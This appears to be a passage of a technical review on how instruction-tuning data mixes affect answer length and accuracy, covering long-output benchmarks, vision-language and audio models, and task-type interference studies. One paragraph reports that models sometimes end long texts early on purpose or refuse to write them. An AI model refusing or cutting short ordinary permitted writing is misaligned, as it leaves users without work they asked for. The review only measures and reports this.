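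*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) asked 26 models for answers of ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words. At 4,096 words or more, no model consistently scored above 40 out of 100. The scoring formula is much stricter than LongWriter's, so even a modest shortfall can produce a low score. An answer 18% too short scores 40, and one half the requested length scores 8, compared with 50 under LongWriter's formula.

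At 8,192 words, the LongWriter models scored 22 and 32 points higher than the chat models they were compared with. But averaged over all ten lengths, LongWriter-8B scored 31.9 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 38.1, so the gain on long texts came with lower scores at other lengths. o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, had the highest average, at 75.4.

When the researchers asked models how many words they had written, the models tended to overestimate the length of their long answers. This overestimate could lead a model to stop before reaching the requested length, whatever its training data looked like. But the reports do not directly measure how a model tracks length, since GLM-4-9B-Chat gave roughly the number in the request even when its answer was much shorter.

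The models sometimes ended the text early on purpose or refused to write it. At 8,192 words, they did this in more than 10% of answers on average. Zhang and colleagues also saw refusals from a base model, which suggests that instruction tuning is not the only cause.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, showed that counting can be part of the problem. They gave three small chat models their own summaries and asked how long these were. The errors grew with the length of the text. They then inserted a running count after each sentence as the models wrote. With word targets between 100 and 400, Qwen3-8B's summaries of government reports missed by an average of 61 words without the count and 21 with it. The judge's quality score barely changed, from 4.95 out of 5 to 4.93.

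On more general questions, the running count sometimes led models to fill the target length with lower-quality text, and Xiao and colleagues had to fine-tune them further to correct this. They did not test targets above 400 words. Poor counting explains why a model misses a target by some margin, but it less naturally explains the GLM-4-9B experiment, where the same base model stopped at 900 or 1,800 words depending on 1.9% of its data.

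### Very long output in current models

Some earlier limits on answer length were set by the companies that ran the models. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic capped a single answer from GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words, so neither model could have written 10,000 words in one answer, whatever its training. *Lost in Context* (2026) lists maximum settings of 64,000 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 128,000 for OpenAI's o4-mini.

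Raising a model's output limit does not ensure that it writes up to that limit. Zhang and colleagues asked the 26 models they tested for 32,768 words, or for as much as the developer's stated maximum allowed. Even in the longest tenth of their outputs, only seven models, all from the Claude and Qwen families, reached the target.

Models from later in 2025 do better. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked for 2,000 stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and had a model search them for contradictions, such as a character whose name changes.

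| Model | Average length (words) | Contradictions per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6,237 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.31 |
| Grok-4 | 2,765 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.71 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 13,393 | 0.67 |

The best models now write stories of the requested length in one answer, though others still stop at a third of that length. Longer stories contain more contradictions, but roughly in proportion to their length, so the text does not seem to get much worse as it goes on. The automatic search for contradictions may miss some, especially between distant passages.

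LongWriter-Zero wrote 13,393 words, well over the requested length. At a typical rate for English, that is about 17,000 tokens, more than the 14,000-token limit during its reinforcement learning. If the count excludes the model's plan and the text is not padded with repetition, this result shows that a model can write more than the longest answer it practiced.

Much longer texts still require several steps. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) asked GPT models for more than 200,000 tokens in 20 parts. GPT-5's essays averaged about 313,000 characters (roughly 80,000 tokens, or 40% of the target), eleven times as long as GPT-4o mini's.

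When asked for reports of a few thousand words, some models now write too much more often than too little. *MA-Bench* (2026) tests operational planning by having models write briefs. GPT-6 Astra wrote about 7,100 words per brief with no length limit and about 2,300 with a 3,000-word limit, which it never exceeded. Claude Opus 5 exceeded the limit in 27 of 30 briefs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash exceeded it in all 30, typically writing more than 5,000 words.

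## Vision-language models trained on short answers

A vision-language model takes an image and a request and answers in words. It usually has an image encoder that turns the image into vectors, a language model that writes the answer, and a connector that converts the vectors into a form the language model can process like words. Developers instruction-tune it on images paired with requests and answers. Much of this data comes from visual question answering, an academic task that involves answering questions about images, usually in a word or two.

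Two models from 2023 had opposite weaknesses. LLaVA was trained on 158,000 examples generated with GPT-4, including conversations, detailed descriptions and reasoning about images. It did well in conversation but badly on tests that require one-word answers, and it tended to answer "yes" to yes/no questions. InstructBLIP, trained on a mix of LLaVA's data and academic question-answering data, did better on the short-answer tests but worse in conversation. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that InstructBLIP answered "yes" when shown a photo of a man ironing clothes on the back of a car and asked, "Is this unusual? Please explain in detail."

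### Prompts that leave the length open

Liu and colleagues attribute InstructBLIP's brevity partly to its training prompts, such as "Q: {Question} A: {Answer}", which did not indicate whether a short or a long answer was wanted.

Suppose 70% of the training answers to yes/no questions are a single word and the other 30% go on to explain. If nothing in the question indicates which kind of answer is right, training pushes the probability of stopping after "yes" towards 70%. A model that always picks the most probable next token will then stop every time. Now suppose every question with a one-word answer also includes a sentence asking for one. In training, questions without that sentence always have long answers, so the model can learn to write at length for them even though they make up only 30% of the data.

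The other reason is that InstructBLIP's developers trained only the connector and left the language model unchanged. The connector's output therefore had to control the length of the answer, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the connector was too small to do this well. In the experiment on a single classification task, 100 trained vectors were enough to make a frozen model answer "True" or "False". So a small component can make a language model brief, but making it brief only for some requests is probably harder.

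### One sentence added to the question

Liu and colleagues added the sentence "Answer the question using a single word or phrase" to the end of questions with short answers. They also trained the language model together with the connector. An earlier remedy was to rewrite the short answers in a conversational style with ChatGPT, which takes much more work.

The sentence had an effect even before instruction tuning, when the researchers had trained only the connector. The language model was Vicuna, a version of LLaMA that other developers had already tuned on chat data. When asked for the color of the man's shirt, the model answered "The man is wearing a yellow shirt," both with and without the "Q: … A:" format. With the added sentence, it answered "Yellow."

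This suggests why the sentence might protect long answers during training. Suppose the model gives "Yellow" a 1% probability of starting its answer to the plain question and a 50% probability when the sentence is present. The loss on that word is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, in the first case and −ln 0.5, or about 0.7, in the second. With the sentence, the model has much less to learn about the format, so training pushes it less towards short answers in general. The soft prompt in the two-stage method for avoiding format specialization worked similarly, but it had to be trained, whereas the sentence is ordinary English.

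Liu and colleagues measured the effect by changing the training of a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA one step at a time. VQA-v2 is a large visual question-answering dataset. GQA tests short answers, MME tests yes/no answers, and MM-Vet uses GPT-4 to grade answers to more conversational requests.

| Model | GQA | MME | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | – | 809.6 | 25.5 |
| LLaVA with VQA-v2 added | 47.0 | 1197.0 | 27.7 |
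| The same, with the format sentence | 46.8 | 1323.8 | 26.3 |
| InstructBLIP (14 billion parameters) | 49.5 | 1212.8 | 25.6 |

The format sentence raised the MME score by 127 points, enough to overtake InstructBLIP. But the gain is on yes/no questions, and it may partly reflect practice with the wording, since the researchers list the same sentence in their MME test prompts. The MM-Vet score fell by 1.4 points, although we would expect it to rise if the sentence restored fuller answers.

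Adding VQA-v2 without the format sentence raised the MM-Vet score by 2.2 points, so the table also doesn't show the original problem, as short answers did not measurably harm conversation at this stage. MM-Vet may be a poor test of the problem, because GPT-4 grades whether an answer is correct and helpful, and a brief answer can be both.

The evidence for longer answers comes from examples. Liu and colleagues' final model, LLaVA-1.5, wrote about 110 words when asked to explain the ironing photo in detail, one sentence when asked to explain it briefly, and "Yellow" when asked for the shirt's color in a single word or phrase.

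LLaVA-1.5 could write long answers although most of its training examples had short ones. Of its 665,000 examples, about 467,000, or 70%, came from datasets whose answers are mostly words, option letters, short captions or image coordinates. The other 30% were LLaVA's original examples and 40,000 text-only ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT. But the long answers probably make up a much larger share of the text than of the examples, and the training loss is calculated over tokens rather than examples.

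LLaVA-1.5 also followed format instructions that were not in its training data. VizWiz, a set of questions from visually impaired people about pictures, includes some questions that can't be answered from the picture. When the prompt told the model to reply "Unanswerable" in such cases, its accuracy on these questions rose from 11.1% to 67.8%.

The comparison with InstructBLIP does not isolate the effect of the prompt, because LLaVA-1.5 also has a trained language model, a different connector and the ShareGPT conversations. Liu and colleagues report that adding ShareGPT made answers about images longer and more detailed. When asked for a travel blog post about a photo of Waikiki, the original LLaVA wrote four paragraphs, while LLaVA-1.5 wrote a longer post with a section for each day. The change in the training mix may therefore have helped, along with the prompt.

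### Cambrian-1 and the "answer machine"

In *Cambrian-1*, Tong, Brown and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 10 million instruction examples from public sources, then selected a better-balanced subset of about 7 million. Models they trained on this data did well on question-answering tests but gave curt replies in conversation. Tong and colleagues call this the "answer machine phenomenon" and suspect that too many short-answer tasks had made the language model lose its ability to converse.

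They trained the language model as well as the connector, so the problem can arise even when the language model isn't frozen. Liu and colleagues partly blamed InstructBLIP's brevity on its frozen language model.

Some of the datasets already had format instructions. Tong and colleagues added them to 22 more, choosing the wording to fit the answers:

| Dataset | What it contains | Added instruction |
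|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Questions about charts | Answer using a single number or phrase |
| DocVQA | Questions about documents | Give the short answer directly |
| Inter-GPS | Geometry problems | Answer with the letter |
| Design2Code | Web pages to reproduce | Directly provide the HTML code |
| MathInstruct | Mathematics problems | First show the reasoning, then the final answer |

Some of these instructions ask for long outputs, so the method labels the expected format in general, not only brevity.

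Tong and colleagues report that adding the instructions improved conversation dramatically and left benchmark scores unchanged. They also report better answers to mathematics problems, where the instructions encouraged the model to reason first. They compared versions with and without the added instructions, rather than different selections of data, so this is the best evidence here that instructions explaining the short answers can restore longer ones without changing the mix.

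But the only evidence for better conversation is sample chats. Tong and colleagues report no average answer length and no conversation score, and they argue that the field needs a test like Chatbot Arena for models that take images. They also compared five mixtures of 1.35 million examples with different shares of each kind of data, but scored them only on benchmarks. We therefore can't tell whether reducing the share of short answers would have helped conversation as much as the instructions did.

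In the samples, the version without the added instructions could still give longer responses, but it needed extra prompting. This suggests that the model had not forgotten how to converse, and that short answers had become its default when a request did not specify a format.

### An audio model that recovered with twelve stories

Clear requests were not enough for the audio model in *SALMONN*. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2023) connected two audio encoders to a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna. They left Vicuna's own parameters unchanged and trained the connector and a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters that adjust the language model's output. The model was first trained to transcribe speech and caption sounds, then trained on about 2.3 million examples of 12 tasks, including translation, emotion recognition and question answering.

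When asked for a story about a sound clip, the trained model never wrote one. It responded as if it had been asked to do a familiar task, such as captioning the clip. Tang and colleagues call this task over-fitting and explain it with Bayes' rule. For an audio clip $X$, an instruction $I$ and a response $Y$,

$$P(Y \mid X, I) = \frac{P(Y \mid X)\,P(I \mid Y, X)}{P(I \mid X)}$$

The factor $P(Y \mid X)$ is the probability of a response given this clip alone, without the instruction. The factor $P(I \mid Y, X)$ measures how well the instruction fits the response. The denominator is the same for every response, so it does not affect which one is most probable.

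Suppose that, after training, a model shown a clip assigns 99.9% of the probability to captions and 0.1% to stories. The user then asks for a story, and this request fits a story 100 times better than a caption. Multiplying the story's probability by 100 gives 0.1, compared with 0.999 for the caption, so the model is still about ten times as likely to write a caption. If stories had started with 5% of the probability, the same calculation would give 5 for the story and 0.95 for the caption, and the model would be about five times as likely to write a story.

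Format prompts and the task mix affect different factors in the same formula. A format prompt makes the instruction a better guide to the kind of answer, which changes $P(I \mid Y, X)$. Adding long answers to the data raises their probability before the instruction is considered, $P(Y \mid X)$. Either change can be enough to produce long answers if the other factor is not too unfavorable. LLaVA-1.5 had nearly 200,000 conversational examples, so a clear prompt may have been enough. SALMONN's training data, by contrast, contained no stories.

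Tang and colleagues recovered storytelling without any training by weakening the adapter. When they reduced its scaling factor from 4 to about 2, the model suddenly began to follow requests for stories, but it performed considerably worse on its training tasks. They therefore used the weakened model to write 12 stories about sound clips, restored the adapter to full strength, and trained it on one story per step for 12 steps.

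After these 12 steps, the model followed every request for a story, and its responses went from an average of 8 different words to 83. It also followed the instruction in 98% of spoken questions, up from 29%. The losses on its trained tasks were mostly small. Its error rate for transcribing clear speech stayed at 2.1%, although one of its two captioning scores fell from 47.6 to 40.3.

To find out which kind of training data was needed, the researchers tried several alternatives:

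| Extra training | Story requests followed | Different words per response | Repetitive responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7.8 | 0.2% |
| Stories about sound clips | 100% | 82.6 | 0.1% |
| Long answers to questions | 100% | 59.8 | 4.6% |
| Long speech transcripts | 0% | 7.9 | 0.1% |
| Stories from text alone, without audio | 3% | 8.5 | 0.1% |

Long transcripts did not help, so the length of the training answers cannot be the whole explanation. The audio almost completely determines a transcript, so training on longer ones does not make other kinds of response more likely. The stories also worked only when paired with audio, which seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that text-only conversations lengthened answers about images. But Liu and colleagues used 40,000 conversations and trained the whole language model, so the two results are not directly comparable.

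The quick recovery suggests that training had suppressed the model's ability to tell stories without destroying it. This is less surprising than it would be for BLOOMZ or T0, because SALMONN's training never changed Vicuna's own parameters. A response with 83 different words is closer to a paragraph or two than to an essay, and the word count does not measure quality.

Text-only models trained on Super-NaturalInstructions also did badly on open-ended requests, even though the collection has detailed task definitions, probably because few of its tasks have long answers. A format prompt can separate long answers from short ones only if the model has learned to write long answers, either from the same collection or in earlier training.

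### Pages of text about images

The examples from LLaVA-1.5 and Cambrian-1 are at most several paragraphs long, not reports of thousands of words. *LongWriter-V* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that vision-language models could take in up to 128,000 tokens of text and images but struggled to write coherently beyond 1,000 words. It attributes this mainly to a lack of long answers in the instruction data, the same explanation that *LongWriter* gave for text-only models.

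As a remedy, *LongWriter-V* introduced a collection of 22,158 examples, each with several images and an answer of up to 10,000 words. It used the collection to train the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, starting from models that were already instruction-tuned.

Tu and colleagues then used preference training to keep the long answers faithful to the images. This training normally requires people to compare whole answers, which is expensive when each one has 3,000 words. The researchers instead divided an answer into segments, corrected them one after another, and trained the model to prefer the corrected version to the original. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored higher than GPT-4o on the researchers' own test of six long-writing tasks. The score reflects both the long answers and the preference training, so it does not show how much the long answers contributed.

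Adding richer answers to the training data need not reduce scores on short-answer tests. *OmniAlign-V* (2025) introduces 200,000 training examples with complex questions and varied response formats. Models trained on them matched human preferences better and performed as well as before, or better, on standard visual question answering. Because the new examples change both the mix and the formats, the results support adding better data but do not test whether prompts alone would have been enough.

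### Whether task type is the right unit

If one added sentence can change what a model learns from a question, two datasets of the same task type may have quite different effects. In *DATAPROPHET*, Qi, He and colleagues (2026) tested how training on one visual dataset affects scores on others. They chose 14 datasets, two from each of seven task families, such as charts, documents, counting and spatial reasoning. They trained a separate copy of InternVL3-2B on 20,000 examples from each dataset and tested every copy on all 14.

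The largest gains came when the training and test data belonged to the same dataset. Across different datasets, a shared task family poorly predicted the size of the gain. Training on OCR-VQA, which involves reading text in images, improved the score on ScreenQA, another text-reading dataset, by 17.9%, but it improved the score on GeomVerse, which belongs to a different family, by 21.7%. The gain between two datasets also depended on which one was used for training. Training on the document dataset DocVQA improved the score on a spatial reasoning dataset by 26.1%, while training on that spatial dataset improved the DocVQA score by 15.9%.

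These percentages are relative to the untrained model's score, so they are hard to compare across tests. A gain of two points is 5.7% if the starting score is 35, but 2.9% if it is 70. Some of the surprising transfer and asymmetry may therefore come from low starting scores on certain tests.

The families also group datasets by subject or skill rather than by the kind of answer. ChartQA and Chart2Text are both about charts, but ChartQA consists of questions to answer, while Chart2Text requires written descriptions. The results are good evidence against assuming that all chart data has the same effect. They are weaker evidence about task types defined by the form of the answer, such as those in the experiments on classification and writing.

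Qi and colleagues also looked for a way to predict the effect of a training dataset $s$ on a test $t$ without training a model:

$$M = S_Q \, S_A \, S_I \times V_s \times \frac{P_s}{P_t}$$

The factors $S_Q$, $S_A$ and $S_I$ measure how similar the questions, answers and images in the two datasets are. $V_s$ measures the variety of the training questions, and $P_s$ and $P_t$ are the model's perplexity on the correct answers in the training and test data.

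The predicted rankings had an average Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.86 with the measured ones. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so about 93% of pairs were in the right order. The average fell to 0.81 when the predictions didn't use the similarity of the answers, and to 0.49 when they didn't use perplexity.

Adding answer length to the formula lowered $\tau$ by 0.15. Harada and colleagues found something similar for text-only models, but both results provide little evidence about long-form writing because most of the tests have short answers. Including length in an unhelpful way could also lower the correlation, even if length itself is informative.

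Harada and colleagues found larger gains from datasets with lower perplexity, but Qi and colleagues' formula predicts larger gains from training data with higher perplexity. Qi and colleagues suggest that models learn more from harder examples. The studies use different models, data and tests, so a rule for choosing instruction data that works in one setting may fail in the other.

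## Predicting accuracy on an unseen task from the training mix

No instruction collection covers everything that users will ask for, so a model's usefulness depends partly on how well it handles unseen tasks, meaning those left out of its training. Essay writing is nearly an unseen task for a model trained on an academic collection. Early studies of these collections found that training on more tasks raises scores on unseen ones, and they generally recommended adding more. Later experiments measured the effect of each task type and found that some types do harm.

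### More training tasks, higher scores

Wei and colleagues trained versions of FLAN on one to seven clusters of tasks and tested them on three other clusters: natural language inference, commonsense reasoning, and answering questions from memory. The average score rose with every added cluster except sentiment analysis, which added very little, and had not levelled off at seven. The researchers added clusters in order from most tasks to fewest, so they could not tell which cluster contributed most.

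Super-NaturalInstructions gives a clearer curve, because Wang and colleagues chose the training tasks at random. Each doubling of the number of tasks raised the score on unseen tasks by about the same amount. Their 3-billion-parameter model scored 48.4 ROUGE-L after training on 128 tasks and 54.3 on all 757, a gain of about 2.3 points per doubling. More examples of the same tasks helped much less, since the score levelled off at 64 examples per task. The gain therefore seems to come from new tasks rather than more data.

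Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *OPT-IML*, combined eight collections into one of nearly 2,000 tasks. They trained a 30-billion-parameter base model, OPT, on random sets of 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 tasks. As the number of tasks grew, scores rose on unseen tasks, including those of new types, but not on the tasks in every training set. When the researchers increased the number of task types from 4 to 93, scores on unseen tasks improved with no worked examples in the prompt but tended to fall with five. The first four types already contained 673 tasks, which may have left less to gain from adding more types.

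The share of training examples drawn from each of the eight collections also affected scores, even when the tasks stayed the same. When Iyer and colleagues sampled in proportion to size, 71% of the examples came from Super-NaturalInstructions. Their final mix reduced this to 25% and gave more weight to FLAN and P3. The score on unseen FLAN tasks, without worked examples in the prompt, rose from 79.2 to 88.8, but the score on reasoning tasks, with five worked examples, fell from 23.4 to 13.1.

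Two additions to the mix gave the model more practice in writing. The first, a small share of examples whose answers explain the reasoning before the conclusion, raised the average score on two unseen reasoning tasks from 12.2 to 31.6. The second, ordinary text from OPT's pretraining data, improved results on unseen tasks until it made up about a tenth of training. Larger amounts still raised overlap scores on written answers but lowered accuracy on tasks where the model picks an option.

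None of these curves shows whether more tasks help with long-form writing. The answers in all 13 of FLAN's test datasets are either a choice between options or a short fact. Wang and colleagues allowed at most 128 tokens per answer and tested nothing longer than short descriptions of data. Iyer and colleagues allowed 256 tokens, and their longest answers were summaries and dialogue replies.

Even for short answers, the evidence doesn't show whether variety itself improves accuracy. Adding tasks changes both how many tasks are in the mix and which ones, so accuracy could rise because variety helps or because the added tasks were useful.

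### Eight task types from the same papers

Earlier studies of how one task affects another mostly compared separate datasets, which differ in subject as well as task type. In September 2026, Siboni and Rostami removed the difference in subject by generating every task from 110 papers on how the brain controls movement. GPT-5-mini turned passages from these papers into questions and answers of eight types:

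| Task type | What the model has to do | Average reference answer (words) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | Fill in a blank | 1.4 |
| Single choice | Pick the one correct option | 7.8 |
| Matching | Pair terms with definitions | 7.9 |
| Causal explanation | Explain a cause or mechanism | 18.3 |
| Multiple choice | Pick all the correct options | 25.2 |
| Definition | Define a term | 32.2 |
| Multi-hop question | Combine two pieces of evidence | 34.9 |
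| Critique | Assess whether a method is valid | 36.8 |

They used the 88 oldest papers for training and the 22 newest for testing. Each run used 6,000 training examples, split equally among the chosen task types, with none from the task type being tested. They did 751 training runs in total, on five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

The researchers focused on causal explanations, multi-hop questions and critiques because the two largest models scored below 22% on these tasks before training. The same models already scored about 79% on single-choice questions.

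For each tested type $T$, Siboni and Rostami describe accuracy with a linear regression:

$$y_T = \mu_T + \sum_{S \neq T} \beta_S\, z_S + \varepsilon$$

Here $y_T$ is the accuracy on $T$ after training, and the sum covers the seven types other than $T$. The variable $z_S$ is 1 if type $S$ is in the training mix and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $\beta_S$ is the change in accuracy on $T$ from adding $S$ to the mix. Each tested type has its own coefficients and its own constant $\mu_T$, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual.

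Because the total number of examples is fixed, the coefficient measures the benefit of the added examples minus the benefit of the examples they replace.

The model is additive, so it gives each task type the same effect whatever else is in the mix. This is a strong simplification, but with it a few dozen runs are enough to estimate the seven effects on a tested type.

### The number of tasks and their average effect

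Suppose there are three training types, A, B and C, and training on different combinations gives these accuracies on a fourth type:

| Training mix | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A | 24% |
| B | 22% |
| C | 17% |
| A and B | 26% |
| A and C | 21% |
| B and C | 19% |
| A, B and C | 23% |

The best mix is A and B, because C lowers accuracy. But the average accuracy is 21% with one type, 22% with two and 23% with three, so someone who looked only at these averages would train on all three.

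One explanation fits all seven results exactly. Accuracy starts at 20%, A adds 4 points, B adds 2, and C takes away 3. The number of types has no effect of its own.

A different explanation fits the results equally well. Each task type in the mix adds 1 point for variety, and in addition A adds 3 points, B adds 1 and C subtracts 4. For A and B together, the first explanation gives 20 + 4 + 2 = 26, and the second gives 20 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 26. The two explanations predict the same score for every possible mix of these types, so no further runs with these types could distinguish them.

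Siboni and Rostami prove this for any number of types. The size of a mix, $d$, is the number of types it contains, so $d = \sum_S z_S$. Add a term $\gamma d$ to the regression to represent the effect of size. Then raise every $\beta_S$ by some constant $c$ and lower $\gamma$ by the same amount. The first change adds $c$ for each type in the mix, and the second subtracts $c$ times the size of the mix, so they cancel:

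$$c \sum_S z_S - c\,d = 0$$

The predictions do not change, so no data can determine $\gamma$ separately from the average of the $\beta_S$. The same problem arises in models that let types interact.

A second part of the proof shows that the slope of a curve of accuracy against the number of tasks is the average of the estimated effects if every type appears equally often at each size. In the example, that is (4 + 2 − 3)/3 = 1 point.

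The experimental results are consistent with this. Across 12 combinations of model, texts and tested type, the measured slopes correlated with the average effects at 0.90. On Qwen3-32B, average accuracy on causal explanations rose from 21.3% with one training type to 36.4% with six, while accuracy on definitions fell from 32.0% to 29.0%.

The proof shows that the older curves cannot justify adding every available task, though it does not show that variety is useless. Wang and colleagues chose tasks at random, so their curve is good evidence that the average task in their collection helped with their tests, but many individual tasks could still have done harm. Siboni and Rostami's warning about the all-subsets study by Jung and Jung is also based on this proof.

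### Effects that differ by direction

The effects of individual task types predict accuracy much better than the number of types does. Siboni and Rostami left out one mix at a time and predicted its accuracy from the others. Predictions based on which types were in the mix explained 77% of the variation in accuracy on Qwen3-32B and 75% on Mistral. With a second set of texts, abstracts on cancer immunotherapy, they explained 56%. A linear fit using only the number of types explained 11%, less than 1% and 15%, respectively.

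The additive model misses some of the pattern. Allowing for interactions between pairs of task types raised the first two figures to 84% and 85% but lowered the third to 52%.

The table shows some of the effects on Qwen3-32B, in percentage points. Each number is the change in accuracy when that task type replaces an average one in the training mix.

| Pair of types | Effect of the first on the second | Effect of the second on the first |
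|---|---|---|
| Definitions, multi-hop questions | +5.3 | −1.2 |
| Critiques, multi-hop questions | −9.7 | −3.9 |
| Critiques, causal explanations | −2.4 | +3.1 |
| Multi-hop questions, causal explanations | +10.7 | +2.6 |

Training on definitions helps with multi-hop questions, but training on multi-hop questions hurts accuracy on definitions. Adding multi-hop questions to a mix lowered that accuracy by 1.9 points outright, so the harm isn't only relative to an average task type.

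The two directions clearly differed in 14 of the 28 pairs of types on Qwen3-32B and in 13 on Mistral. With 95% intervals, we would expect only one or two such differences by chance. The two directions had clear effects of opposite sign in only three pairs on Qwen3-32B and four on Mistral.

A direct comparison, without a regression, also shows that critiques hurt accuracy on multi-hop questions. After training on the six other types, Qwen3-32B answered 32.1% of multi-hop questions correctly. With critiques added, it answered 22.0% correctly, barely more than the 20% it scored before any training. Each of the six types lost only a seventh of its examples to make room for the critiques, which is unlikely to explain a 10-point drop.

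Siboni and Rostami do not know why critiques interfere. Answers to critiques and multi-hop questions have almost the same average length, so average length does not explain the interference.

### Predictions recorded before the test runs

A regression can describe past runs well and still fail on new ones. It fits eight numbers for each tested type, and researchers who already know the results may unintentionally choose an analysis that suits them. Siboni and Rostami therefore recorded their predictions before training the models that would test them.

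For each tested type, they kept the training types with positive coefficients and dropped the rest. The predicted gain over an equal mix of all seven types is the sum of the dropped coefficients with its sign reversed. They then trained three models on the selected mix and three on the equal mix, with the same total number of examples.

| Model and texts | Tested type | Types kept | Predicted gain (points) | Measured gain (points) |
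|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, movement papers | Causal explanations | 4 | +2.6 | −0.9 |
| | Multi-hop questions | 4 | +9.9 | +11.9 |
| | Critiques | 4 | +3.5 | +8.0 |
| Mistral-24B, movement papers | Causal explanations | 5 | +3.8 | +2.5 |
| | Multi-hop questions | 3 | +14.9 | +13.8 |
| | Critiques | 6 | +5.0 | +8.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, cancer abstracts | Causal explanations | 3 | +1.2 | −1.0 |
| | Multi-hop questions | 5 | +2.7 | +3.1 |

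The predictions were off by an average of 2.3 points, compared with 6.2 for a forecast of no change. Predicting from the number of task types gave an average error of more than 9 points, because this method predicts a loss of accuracy for smaller mixes. Both predictions with the wrong sign were small, and neither measured loss was clearly different from zero.

On Qwen3-32B, the selected mix raised accuracy on multi-hop questions from 22% to 34%. It left out critiques and both kinds of choice question. The estimated effects of the choice questions were close to zero, and nearly all of the predicted gain came from dropping critiques.

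This is stronger causal evidence than a correlation between existing datasets and scores. The researchers changed the mix themselves and kept the model, the budget and the training procedure the same, so the mix must have changed the accuracy. The recorded predictions also show that the estimated effects hold for combinations outside the original data, such as the equal mix of seven types.

Mixes with fewer task types also contain more examples of each type, which could raise accuracy by itself. With four types instead of seven, each has 1,500 examples instead of about 857. But Mistral's accuracy on critiques rose by 8.6 points when the researchers dropped only multi-hop questions, which gave each remaining type just 143 more examples. Another six-type mix, which kept multi-hop questions, scored 7.5 points lower than the selected mix in a single run of each. Which type is dropped seems to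 matter more than the extra examples.

The estimates also carried over to other model sizes. Siboni and Rostami tested the mixes they had selected for Qwen3-32B on four smaller versions, again recording their predictions first. The selected mix beat the equal mix in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 4.4 points. The estimates carried over less well to other texts. The effects estimated from the cancer abstracts correlated at only 0.28 and 0.55 with those from the movement papers, although the second experiment had much less data.

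The researchers recorded a prediction that training on the more helpful of two task types last would raise accuracy by half the difference between their effects, but only one of the five pairs tested confirmed it. When Qwen3-4B trained on definitions after critiques, its accuracy on multi-hop questions was 9.6 points higher than with the same examples in the reverse order. For another pair, the effect clearly went the other way. The regression treats a mix as a set, so it can't represent training order, which also made a large difference in Dong and colleagues' experiments with chat data.

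### What the scores leave out

The results are good evidence that task types can interfere with each other. They do not show how any task type affects an essay, because the longest type of answer in these experiments averages 37 words.

The scoring would not extend easily to essays either. Siboni and Rostami scored definitions, explanations, multi-hop answers and critiques by turning sentences into vectors and measuring how similar the vectors are. An answer counts as correct if its similarity to the reference is above 0.85, either as a whole or averaged over its best-matching sentences. GPT-5-mini wrote the references, and no person judged the answers. Two good essays could easily score below 0.85 against each other, just as they can get a low overlap score.

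Even with short answers, the mix affected the form of the output as well as its content. When Mistral trained on all seven other types, 94.4% of its critiques had more than one sentence, but only 0.2% did after the researchers dropped multi-hop questions. Some of the measured interference may therefore come from the model learning a form that matches the reference answers less well. When the researchers compared only one-sentence answers, the two largest gains remained, but two others disappeared or reversed. In both of those cases, one of the models had rarely answered in a single sentence.

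Training on long answers can also make a model write too much on tasks that need short ones. Of 36 runs that trained only on definitions and critiques, 25 failed an automatic check on cloze questions because the model wrote far more than the word or two required. BLOOMZ had the opposite problem, giving short answers on tasks that needed long ones.

Across all the estimated effects, the average length of a task type's answers had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much that type helped. This doesn't contradict Bai and colleagues' experiment with capping the length of training answers, because they measured how much the model wrote, while Siboni and Rostami measured whether short answers were correct.

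Siboni and Rostami started with instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 and Mistral and trained only a small set of added parameters. The same mix may have a different effect on a base model with no earlier instruction tuning.

$y_T$ could also be average essay length or readers' ratings of the essays, instead of accuracy. The regression would then estimate which task types make essays shorter or worse. That would be the most direct test of how the task mix affects long-form writing, but it would need a reliable way to score the essays.

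### Choosing a mix by similarity

Training dozens of models to choose a mix takes a lot of compute, though less than it might seem. For Qwen3-32B, 24 randomly chosen runs took about 22 hours on a single GPU and gave 96% of the benefit of the full set. Picking the training tasks that most resemble the target takes less compute.

Siboni and Rostami tried this by comparing the average vectors of each type's questions and answers. For multi-hop questions and critiques, the mix they chose by similarity scored 3 to 10 points lower than the one they chose with the regression. Similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't represent a case where one task helps another but not the reverse. It also can't distinguish a similar task that helps from one that does harm.

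Ranking the types by how well each worked when trained alone did much better. On the movement papers, it came within 3 points of the regression when both kept the same number of types. But the ranking doesn't determine how many types to keep, and keeping five instead of three for Mistral's multi-hop questions lowered the score by more than 8 points.

Chanda, Sureka and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Mixtures from Task Affinities*, measure similarity by what models do instead of what the texts look like. Their method, TaskPGM, first trains a separate model on each task and compares the models' predictions on each other's data. This gives a similarity $S_{ij}$ for every pair of tasks. It then chooses the share $p_i$ of each task to make the following quantity as large as possible:

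$$E(p) = a \sum_i p_i \sum_j S_{ij} - \frac{b}{2} \sum_i \sum_j S_{ij}\, p_i\, p_j$$

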